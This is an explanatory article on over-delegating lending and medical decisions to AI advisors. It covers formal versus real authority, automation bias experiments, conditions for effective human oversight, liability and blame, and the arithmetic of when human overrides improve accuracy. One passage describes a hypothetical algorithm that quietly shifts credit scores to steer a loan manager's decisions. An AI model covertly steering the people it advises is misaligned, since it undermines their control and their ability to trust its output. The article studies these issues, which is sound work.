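# Preventing over-delegation of critical decisions to AI advisors

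## When has a decision been over-delegated to an AI advisor?

An AI advisor is a system that recommends, scores or ranks options for a decision that a person formally makes. Banks use them to assess loan applications, hospitals to help read scans, and employers to shortlist candidates. The institution keeps a person in charge, partly because people can notice what a model misses and partly because someone must be accountable for mistakes. A decision is over-delegated when the advisor's output settles it in place of the person who is supposed to make it, beyond what the advisor's tested reliability or the institution's rules justify.

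Consumer lending in Germany is an ordinary example. For *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 experts, ten of them employees of lenders, about loans of up to roughly one million euros. After an applicant fills in a form, the bank's system combines internal records with an outside credit score and shows the front-desk advisor a coloured light. Green means that staff should generally approve the loan, red means that they should reject it, and yellow sends the file to a risk analyst for individual review. The systems followed fixed rules and involved no machine learning, but they still give advice. Staff may depart from the light, and one credit-risk expert told the researchers that "people make the decisions".

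Suppose an AI advisor marks a loan application green, and the loan officer glances at the file and approves it. She had the authority to decide and her name is on the approval, but she may not have controlled the outcome.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have a precise way to put the difference. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The superior learns the answer with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior picks her own favourite. An uninformed one accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blind could turn out worse. Her expected payoff is

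u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the profit from her best project, α is the share of that profit she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and g(E) is what it costs her to get informed. The middle term is the rubber stamp. It applies with probability (1 − E)·e, and in those cases the subordinate has real authority.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the loan officer is the superior and the credit system is the subordinate. If she looks properly into 10% of applications and the system has a usable recommendation for 95% (made-up figures), its recommendation settles about 86% of cases, even though she keeps the right to overrule it. This can happen without any laziness on her part, because accepting the proposal is the best move for someone who knows little about the case. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority to subordinates.

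In their model, a subordinate who is given the formal right to decide works harder to get informed, because nobody can overrule him. The analogy fails here. Giving a scoring model the final say does not make it better informed, so the bank cannot justify delegating the decision on those grounds.

Agreement between officer and system therefore proves little. One officer may check every file and agree with every recommendation, while a colleague with an identical record never opens a file. Both would have an override rate of zero, meaning that they never rejected a recommendation, changed it, or stopped it from being carried out. They differ in whether they could have reached a different answer and would have done so on a bad file. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) similarly treats approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask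 for further checks, and actually override or escalate.

Delegation is also distinct from over-delegation. A lender that tests its model on small loans and then writes into policy that the model's approval is enough has delegated those decisions, but not over-delegated them. It would be over-delegating if its policy required staff to review each loan individually and they accepted the model's recommendations without doing so, even if the model were excellent.

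### In, on and out of the loop

Human oversight is the wider set of arrangements by which people monitor an AI system, detect its errors and intervene. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress that oversight has to be deliberate, with an organisation assigning particular people to the job and training them for it. They also distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, where developers watch for drift in a model's accuracy, and from compliance oversight, where someone enforces rules and contracts. The loan officer works in real time, so she would probably never see a slow drift, which shows only across many files.

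Three common labels describe a person's role in an automated system's decisions. A human in the loop takes part in every decision, which the European Commission, quoted by Züger and colleagues, calls "human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can step in. When the human is out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene in the individual case. The loan officer is in the loop. If the bank paid out green-light loans automatically while a supervisor watched a dashboard, the supervisor would be on the loop. The practical limit would then be the one that *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises for AI agents, which is how many of them one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

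A person can hold a position described by one of these labels without influencing the decision. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation and frequently followed the rating. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) uses this case to illustrate "quasi-automation", the scholar Ben Wagner's term for human decisions that follow a system's lead. It recommends that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system acts alone and supervise it accordingly. This presumption is best read as a precaution, since the Durham officers may have followed the rating often while still using their own judgment. It sensibly puts the burden of proof on the organisation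 that says a human decided.

### How the choice narrows before anyone clicks "approve"

Much of the advisor's influence comes before the recommendation. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter with a shortlist, a credit officer with a risk score and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. All of them approve the final choice, but by then the system has ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set one answer as the default. If a recruiter reads only the top ten of 400 applications, the ranking has already eliminated the other 390.

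An application form can filter out information the officer needs. A German bank advisor told Züger and colleagues about an applicant who had taken a severance offer shortly before retirement. His pension would begin in ten months, and the severance pay easily covered the gap. The rating system could not represent this, so it recorded him as having no income and would always have given him a negative rating. A person who knew his circumstances could overrule the rating. If he had applied online through a form with no free-text field, the officer might have received a red light with no hint that there were circumstances to ask about.

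Defaults influence decisions because they are easier to accept than to change. The recommended answer takes one click, while a different answer requires an explanation and perhaps a second signature. When a deadline is close, that extra work can lead the officer to accept the recommendation in borderline cases, even with doubts. People also tend to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for evidence themselves, which psychologists call automation bias.

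An advisor could even adapt to the person it advises. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) describes a hypothetical algorithm that learns from a loan manager's record that he is unjustifiably lenient towards applicants of his own racial group, and then recommends lower credit scores for that group to offset the bias. The correction may well be fair, but the algorithm steers the result even though the manager still has the right to decide. The same technique would work equally well for a less admirable goal.

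The bank may not control which options it considers either. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to commercial language models, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the sign-off. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, gave models 20 two-option business scenarios and tested whether changes of context could reverse their recommendations. Park also compared an open-weight model before and after alignment training, in which a vendor tunes a model towards values such as honesty and harm avoidance. The aligned version was substantially less able to change its answer, even when the context gave legitimate reasons to. Vendors intend some of this rigidity, since the same limits block harmful advice, but a bank's staff may be unable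 to get some answers however they word the question. Because the scenarios were constructed, they show that the constraint exists but not how often it changes a real decision.

### What delegation buys and what it costs

Handing decisions to a model is often right. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which models outperformed loan officers at a small-business lender and underwriters in car lending, and another in which online mortgage lenders processed applications faster without giving up control of risk. The paper's own data come from a Chinese small-business lender where officers make the final decision after an AI recommendation. For loans approved in 2024, the researchers estimate that the officers' choices earned less than the AI's terms would have, by an average of about 0.5% of the loan amount, though the median difference was close to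 zero. Human judgment can also be arbitrary. One of the German interviewees described colleagues who refuse a sound customer because the bank once had a default in the same sector.

The attention an AI advisor saves by sorting incoming cases and condensing long files matters as much as its accuracy, and Park argues that this saving makes AI attractive even when it is imperfect. A sensible institution would base how much it delegates on the stakes. Routine and reversible actions can be delegated broadly, as *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* proposes, while costly or hard-to-reverse ones need stronger authorisation.

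*Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes delegation as a trade in which people gain time for higher-level work but disengage from what the system produces. Errors then go unnoticed and repeat. An officer who misreads a file harms one applicant, but if a form has no way to record severance pay, every applicant who receives it can be turned down.

Over-delegation also weakens accountability, because the officer who signs for a loan still answers for it but may no longer be able to prevent a bad one. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it.

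Whether a decision has been over-delegated also depends on whether the institution can recover when conditions change. The Chinese lender that Chen and colleagues studied used human experts until 2020 and AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Chinese regulators then capped interest rates, which limited the model's ability to offset risky loans by charging more. It rejected so many applications that the company's growth suffered, and the company hired new people to rejoin the process in place of the officers who had made the decisions before. An institution in a field where expertise takes ten years to build might find nobody to hire, and staff who stay on can lose the skill through disuse.

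*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) identified the root of this problem in industrial process plants and flight decks. Designers automate because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators must also monitor a machine that the company installed because it does the job better than they do, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Monitoring gives operators no practice in doing the job, so their skills are rusty when something unusual goes wrong and they have to take over. The most successful systems may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators rarely have to step in.

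### Four conditions for effective oversight

Bainbridge's operator was present and responsible, and could still fail. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what such a person would need in order to succeed. Taking the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, they argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

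- **Causal power.** The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to see that a risk is present and which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control.** The person can choose any available course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
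- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to do the job properly, and no conflicting interest pulls the other way.

On their account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. So an institution that denies its reviewers information and then blames them for a bad approval is blaming people who were not morally responsible for it. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The argument is conceptual, so it cannot show how much each condition matters in practice, though the lending studies give some idea.

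The loan officer's causal power seems strong. German staff can deviate from the light or bypass the system with a manual application, and in China the AI had recommended denial for 61% of the loans that officers approved. But operators may follow a recommendation because they fear being blamed if they override it and it turns out to have been correct. The EDPS counts this as a lack of authority. Sterz and colleagues would class it as a problem of intentions, as they do reluctance to justify an override, because an unattractive option is still a real one. The classification affects the remedy, since a better override button would not help an officer who is afraid to use it.

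**Epistemic access** is the loan officer's weakest point. Züger and colleagues found that many staff did not know whether their system followed fixed rules or had learned from data, and that some experts directly involved in lending greatly overestimated what it could do. In China, the model draws on more than 20,000 variables, while the officer has its report and about half an hour with the applicant and the employee handling the application. She cannot recheck the model's work in that time. She can learn things the model lacks, such as whether the applicant's family would help with repayments or what lies behind an old lawsuit, and Chen and colleagues found that officers added more profit when their notes recorded such information. For epistemic access, having information the model lacks may matter more than understanding the model.

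Her self-control varies with the time of day. The Chinese officers added less value at peak hours and in the half-hour before dinner. The effect was small, around 4% to 6% of a standard deviation in the profit measure.

**Fitting intentions** were a bigger problem. Officers did worse when they had personal ties to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. These effects ranged from about 9% to 16% of a standard deviation. Performance was measured by the lender's profit, and the sample contains only approved loans, so the figures can't be used to identify unfair refusals. The effects are consistent with a conflict that Sterz and colleagues describe in hiring, where the same person has to use the system's advice to meet the employer's goals and also protect others from the system's faults.

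In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to count defaults explicitly when it evaluated its officers. Afterwards, personal ties and Friday targets harmed the officers' decisions less, while fatigue and complicated applications harmed them more. Chen and colleagues attribute the second change to the heavier mental demands of the new policy.

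## Why do experts follow AI advice that is wrong?

In 1992 Mosier and colleagues tested how pilots in a flight simulator responded to an engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire. The cockpit instruments contradicted this advice, but 75% of the pilots followed it, while only 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) begins its account of the evidence with this experiment. The pilots who followed the advice had the authority to ignore it and the information they needed to see that it was wrong, and they presumably wanted to keep the good engine running.

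Mosier's group later defined automation bias by the errors it produces. A person commits an error of commission by acting on a wrong cue, as the pilots did, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a pilot using autopilot makes an error of omission by missing a drift in altitude that the altimeter shows.

Omission errors are a risk wherever people use AI to flag problems, because people can start to treat a missing flag as evidence that nothing is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small and the test set contained unusually many AI errors, so the drop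 may be smaller in a clinic. A loan officer would make the same kind of mistake by treating the lack of a fraud alert as a completed fraud check.

### Failing to look, and looking but deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues at Delft distinguish a weak and a strong form of automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the system without consulting available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, they have considered that evidence, and may have reached their own answer, but still follow the system.

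In a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, cited as an example of weak bias, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system. In simple scenarios, incorrect decision support increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no decision support, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

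Rosbach and colleagues (2025), cited as evidence of strong bias toward AI advice, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own independent assessment for the AI's. The switch improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one 38 times.

A pathologist who is unsure of her estimate may not be showing bias when she defers to a system that is usually right, even if doing so sometimes leads to an error. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people overtrust a system when they rely on it more than its reliability warrants, however confident they feel. They imagine a loan officer who hesitantly judges a gig worker creditworthy but accepts the scoring system's high-risk label because the system has generally served her well. Her low confidence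 does not excuse her, because she knows that the system learned from data with too few gig workers and so has a specific reason to distrust it in this case.

The reply works for the loan officer, but Rosbach's pathologists had no such warning, and one bad switch by a pathologist does not show that she trusted the AI too much. Evidence that switches do more harm than good overall would be better, but a split of 38 to 29 could easily be chance. Klingbeil and colleagues ran a trust game in 2024 that gives stronger support. Among players who thought their partner was very likely to refuse to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when given advice to cooperate that was labeled as coming from an AI. Advice attributed to a human expert had no significant effect.

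The distinction affects what an institution should fix. An expert who never looks at the evidence needs time and a reason to look, while one who looks but then defers to the AI needs grounds for trusting her own reading. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude cases where an unreasonable workload makes the evidence practically inaccessible. If a bank allows an officer two minutes for a forty-page file, they would not call her biased for accepting the recommendation, and the fault lies with whoever set the time limit.

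### How reliable advice lowers people's guard

Anchoring is the influence of a first suggestion on later judgment. A radiologist who reads a diagnosis before studying the scan may look for features that fit it and overlook the ones that don't.

The best-known demonstration in medicine combined anchoring with a run of good advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

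Sánchez points out that the researchers simulated the AI, that its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment also compared right advice with wrong advice, so some of the gap comes from good suggestions helping the readers. It does not measure how much worse the readers did with wrong advice than they would have done alone.

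Experience seems to protect people from some errors more than others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans, some of which had false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% when they saw the marks. The very experienced readers' ratings did not change. But Mosier's group found in 1998 that experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones, meaning they missed more problems that the automation had not flagged. One possible explanation is that experts can use their knowledge to reject a false mark, but a missing alarm gives them nothing to evaluate.

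Complacency means checking a system less carefully after it has proved reliable. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) tracked trust from case to case. They gave 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, 21 short cases, each with an AI recommendation to accept or reject. The first four recommendations were correct. The fifth was wrong, and average trust dropped sharply before the clinicians learned the answer, but 28 of the 68 still accepted it. Over the whole experiment, clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though the AI was wrong in 11 of the 21 cases and they received immediate feedback after every decision.

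On average, the clinicians trusted bad advice less than good advice, but they still often accepted the bad advice. Trust in one recommendation also predicted trust in the next, which could reflect complacency but could equally reflect consistent habits in filling in rating scales.

**Rare errors** are harder to deal with than the experiments suggest, because deferring to a good system is usually the right choice. In a made-up example, an AI advisor gives the right yes-or-no answer on 98% of loan applications, a loan officer alone would be right on 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 applications they would disagree 164 times, with the advisor right in 147 cases and the officer in 17. If the officer always defers, she makes the right choice in about nine disagreements out of ten, but she also accepts all 20 of the advisor's mistakes, three of which she would have made herself.

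Being more sceptical in general would not help this officer much, because most of her extra overrides would be wrong. She needs something that separates the 17 from the 147, such as a fact about the applicant that the system never received.

Workload makes automation bias worse, but a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera also found the bias in people doing a single task, such as reading heart traces or looking for cancer on scans. Researchers had previously explained it mainly by divided attention, as when a pilot has to do five things at once. In Rosbach's experiment, time pressure worsened experts' estimates when they followed wrong advice, but it did not make them follow it more often. Giving reviewers more time should therefore limit the damage from bad advice, but may not change how often they take it.

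A language model can present a wrong diagnosis in confident, well-organised prose, which may make it seem better supported than it is. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, calls this the "fluency trap". Sánchez considers the worry plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Written diagnoses are also harder to check than flagged spots on a scan. A radiologist can look at the spot, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

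### Does the AI label matter, or only the advice?

Training is an obvious way to help experts reject wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had already completed a 20-hour course on how language models work, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

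Physicians offered error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group also named the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician, but the flawed advice still lowered the average score. The same team later tested a behavioural nudge to reduce this effect in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

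Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial may have measured only the ordinary effect of wrong information. Doctors who receive a false lab result or a bad tip from a colleague also make worse diagnoses, and nobody calls that automation bias. The objection is serious because *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025), the trial's registration, treated a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. That gap combines the help the control group got from good advice, the harm bad advice does whatever its source, and any extra deference to a machine.

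Two more groups would separate these explanations. One would diagnose the cases without advice, which would show how much the flawed recommendations worsened physicians' performance. The other would receive the same flawed text under the name of a human consultant. Only a difference between that group and the ChatGPT group would show deference to AI in particular. A group of untrained physicians would also be useful. Without one, the trial shows only that these doctors remained vulnerable after training, not whether the course reduced the effect.

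In an earlier experiment, *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine. Each participant received six accurate pieces of advice and two inaccurate ones. Human experts had written all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Inaccurate advice sharply reduced accuracy in both groups of physicians, and the label made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer in quality when it was labelled as AI advice, but it swayed them just as much.

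Individual physicians differed widely in how they responded to wrong advice. About 28% of the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received it, and another 28% rejected it both times. Among the other physicians, 42% were wrong both times and 17% rejected the advice both times. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would be susceptible, so a hospital could not have used them to choose its reviewers.

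This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, at least for X-rays. But labels can matter in other circumstances. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), a follow-up that used the same X-ray materials but only correct advice, found that physicians were more accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from AI.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran the largest of these labelling experiments, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. They asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work already graded 5 out of 10. A list beside it marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could work out the fair grade by counting. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which made 5 too harsh (the fair grade was 8), and the others saw only one, which made it too lenient (the fair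 grade was 2). The researchers told each teacher, at random, either that a colleague had given the 5 or that an AI had.

When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade. The AI label increased that distance by 0.3 points, or 22%. The label made no significant difference when the grade was too lenient.

A teacher who left the 5 in place would have been 3 points off. When the suggested grade was attributed to a colleague, the average teacher was still nearly 1.5 points from the correct grade, which could be found by counting. Some of this gap may reflect the teachers' own standards, since several wrote that they take illness or learning difficulties into account, and no group graded the work without a suggested mark to show how much. Still, attributing the grade to AI modestly increased an error that was already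 large.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou's explanation for why the effect appeared only for harsh grades is that when the AI is "being strict, people read that as competence." The paper's statistical analysis also attributes much of the effect to how able the teachers thought the grader was. That result is questionable support, though, because the teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both scenarios. They also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice.

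The extra deference appeared among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology. Comparisons between the subgroups were less certain, but a school's most enthusiastic AI user may not be the best person to check the AI's grades.

### When the evidence comes in and beliefs stay put

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would detect a bad AI advisor if they saw the result of every decision immediately. In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels meant nothing, since 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

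The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

The physicians' own treatment choices helped to hide the mistake. At those treatment rates, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and about 14 of the other 30. This difference exists only because fewer patients in the second group got the drug, but it seems to confirm the labels. To notice the mistake, a physician would have to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, and the "highly sensitive" group had only about three untreated patients.

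In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still treated 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct answer was zero.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that this could be reasonable deference. Doctors learn to follow validated protocols unless they have strong grounds not to, the disease was unfamiliar, and nobody had told the physicians whether the AI was validated. That could excuse their treatment decisions, but it is a weaker excuse for their ratings, because they were asked to rate what the drug had done, not what the AI would recommend.

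In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI did not predict how often they gave the drug. The same researchers had found the same pattern among internet volunteers in 2025, using labels they did not describe as AI-generated. A wrong category probably misleads people whoever assigns it, but AI makes it cheaper for an institution to assign one to every patient or borrower. If a bank rejects everyone with a red light, it never learns which of them would have repaid.

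### Experts who ignore good advice

Some experts make the opposite mistake and reject AI advice that is right. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant (*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*). The dermatologists gave their own answer on a sliding scale, saw the AI's answer, and could then revise theirs. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was right on 19 of the 24 images.

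Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so the researchers measured the two halves separately:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which people who were wrong at first switched to correct advice. The dermatologists did so in 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10%.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share in which people who were right at first held out against wrong advice. They did so in 487 of 569 cases, or 85.6%.

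The dermatologists' accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%. Copying the AI every time would have given them 79%. They kept a wrong answer despite good advice 1,245 times and gave up a right answer because of bad advice 82 times. The scoring slightly overstates their stubbornness, because it counted answers near the middle of the scale as wrong and ignored partial moves toward the AI's answer.

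The dermatologists' results are hard to reconcile with those of the nurses who accepted half of the bad recommendations. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that specialists behave differently on tasks within their specialty. Seeing the advice later probably helps too, since the dermatologists committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and Rosbach's pathologists also formed their own assessments first. People who start from the advice may instead judge whether it is plausible, which is an easier test for a wrong answer to pass.

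Küper and colleagues also found that dermatologists who trusted the system more followed more of its advice, both good and bad. Experience had a very small effect in the opposite direction, making people more likely to resist both. Raising or lowering trust across a whole department would therefore exchange one kind of error for the other, without making reviewers better at telling good advice from bad.

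### Who gets blamed for an override

Reviewers sometimes follow a recommendation they don't believe. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools predicted behaviour particularly well but preferred to use them because they reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision. In the United States, physicians who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, may be flagged as overprescribers and could even lose their licence. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count such cases as automation bias, because the person defers for reasons other than trust in the system.

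A little arithmetic shows how blame can settle a decision. Let p be the officer's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong. Let F be the blame she expects for following bad advice and O the blame for overriding good advice. If she wants only to avoid blame, she should override when

p > O / (O + F)

If a loan officer would be blamed equally for a mistaken override and a mistaken approval, she overrides the AI's advice to approve when she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If she would be blamed three times as much for a mistaken override, she needs to be more than 75% sure the advice is wrong. When she is between 50% and 75% sure, she approves loans she thinks are probably bad.

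Some evidence suggests that people blame physicians more for rejecting AI advice than for following it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had 2,000 American adults act as potential jurors. Each read about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation and whose patient was then harmed. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the American experiments as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) similarly found that mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality more harshly if an AI had flagged it than if the AI had missed it too.

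Legal scholars had expected doctors to face greater liability for following AI advice that departs from standard care, and therefore to avoid following it. These experiments suggest that the law could instead push doctors towards following the AI. However, mock jurors read a short summary and already know that the patient was harmed, and in many countries court-appointed experts assess the physician's conduct. Sánchez notes that a clinician may face a claim for misdiagnosis after following wrong advice, or for disregarding available information after rejecting correct advice. The body that handles negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

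Production targets can make experts even more likely to accept the AI's advice. A loan officer who questions a recommendation has less time to meet her own quota, while the benefit of avoiding a bad loan goes to the bank and may not show for years. The Friday slump among Chen and colleagues' loan officers suggests that targets distort judgment, but not that they make officers agree with the AI more often.

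When something goes wrong, the person nearest to the decision tends to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator with limited control over an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. A radiologist is in this position if she has a few seconds to review each scan, works with an AI that is nearly always right, and signs every report.

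*Radiologist burnout* (2026) cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an adverse outcome of an AI system. Another 41% wanted radiologists and manufacturers to share that responsibility.

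## When does a human override improve the decision?

Whether a radiologist who signs every report improves them depends on the comparison. The AI-alone test is whether she and the AI together do better than the AI alone, which would justify paying her to review its output. The human-alone test is whether she does at least as well with the AI as she did without it. A hospital should know this before buying the AI.

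The two tests can give different results for the same AI and the same kind of participants. In one set of experiments, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and, separately, classified pictures of birds, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they passed the human-alone test but failed the AI-alone test. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they passed both. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses these results and suggests that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI.

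A doctor can also improve on an AI's decisions even though using the AI makes her less accurate. This happens if, for example, she is right 90% of the time alone, the AI is right 80% of the time alone, and she is right 85% of the time with the AI.

An institution has to know whether a study compared the human-AI team with the human alone or with the AI alone. If the law requires a person to decide, the comparison with the human alone is the useful one. If the institution is free to automate, the comparison with the AI alone matters, because a reviewer who does worse with the AI than it would do alone costs money and makes the results worse. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies and found that they defined effectiveness inconsistently, so a finding that doctors did better with AI may not show whether the AI would have done better without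 the doctors.

### The arithmetic of overriding

A simple formula gives the result of the AI-alone test. Let e be the AI's error rate. The reviewer rejects a share s of the wrong recommendations, and her replacement is right with probability r, so she repairs e·s·r of all cases. She also rejects a share f of the correct recommendations. If each case has a single right answer, each of those overrides turns a right decision into a wrong one, at a cost of (1 − e)·f. Her net effect on accuracy per case, compared with letting the AI decide, is

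e·s·r − (1 − e)·f

Suppose an AI gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects 60% of those errors, or 30, but she also overrides 5% of the 950 correct recommendations, which adds 47.5 errors. Accuracy falls from 95% to 93.25%. If she would be right in 85% of cases working alone, the reviewed decisions are still more accurate than hers would be, so they pass the human-alone test.

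This reviewer catches most of the AI's mistakes and leaves 95% of its good advice alone, but she still does harm. The AI makes 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so even a small rate of false suspicion produces many bad overrides. To break even, she would have to keep f, the share of correct recommendations she overrides, down to e·s·r/(1 − e), which is 0.03/0.95, or about 3.2%. If the AI's error rate were 1%, the limit would be about 0.6%, or one mistaken override in every 165 correct recommendations.

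The table shows what the same reviewer does to 1,000 decisions at three error rates, with s = 60%, r = 1 and f = 5% throughout.

| AI's error rate | Errors fixed | Errors created | Net effect | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 45 | +15 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 30 | 47.5 | −17.5 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 6 | 49.5 | −43.5 | 0.6% |

Rearranging the formula shows that her overrides help only if s/f is greater than (1 − e)/(e·r). With an error rate of 5%, she must be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a correct one, and with an error rate of 1%, more than 99 times. The reviewer in the example is 12 times as likely. Telling her to be more suspicious would probably raise both s and f, so it might not help her any more than it would help the loan officer with the 98% accurate advisor.

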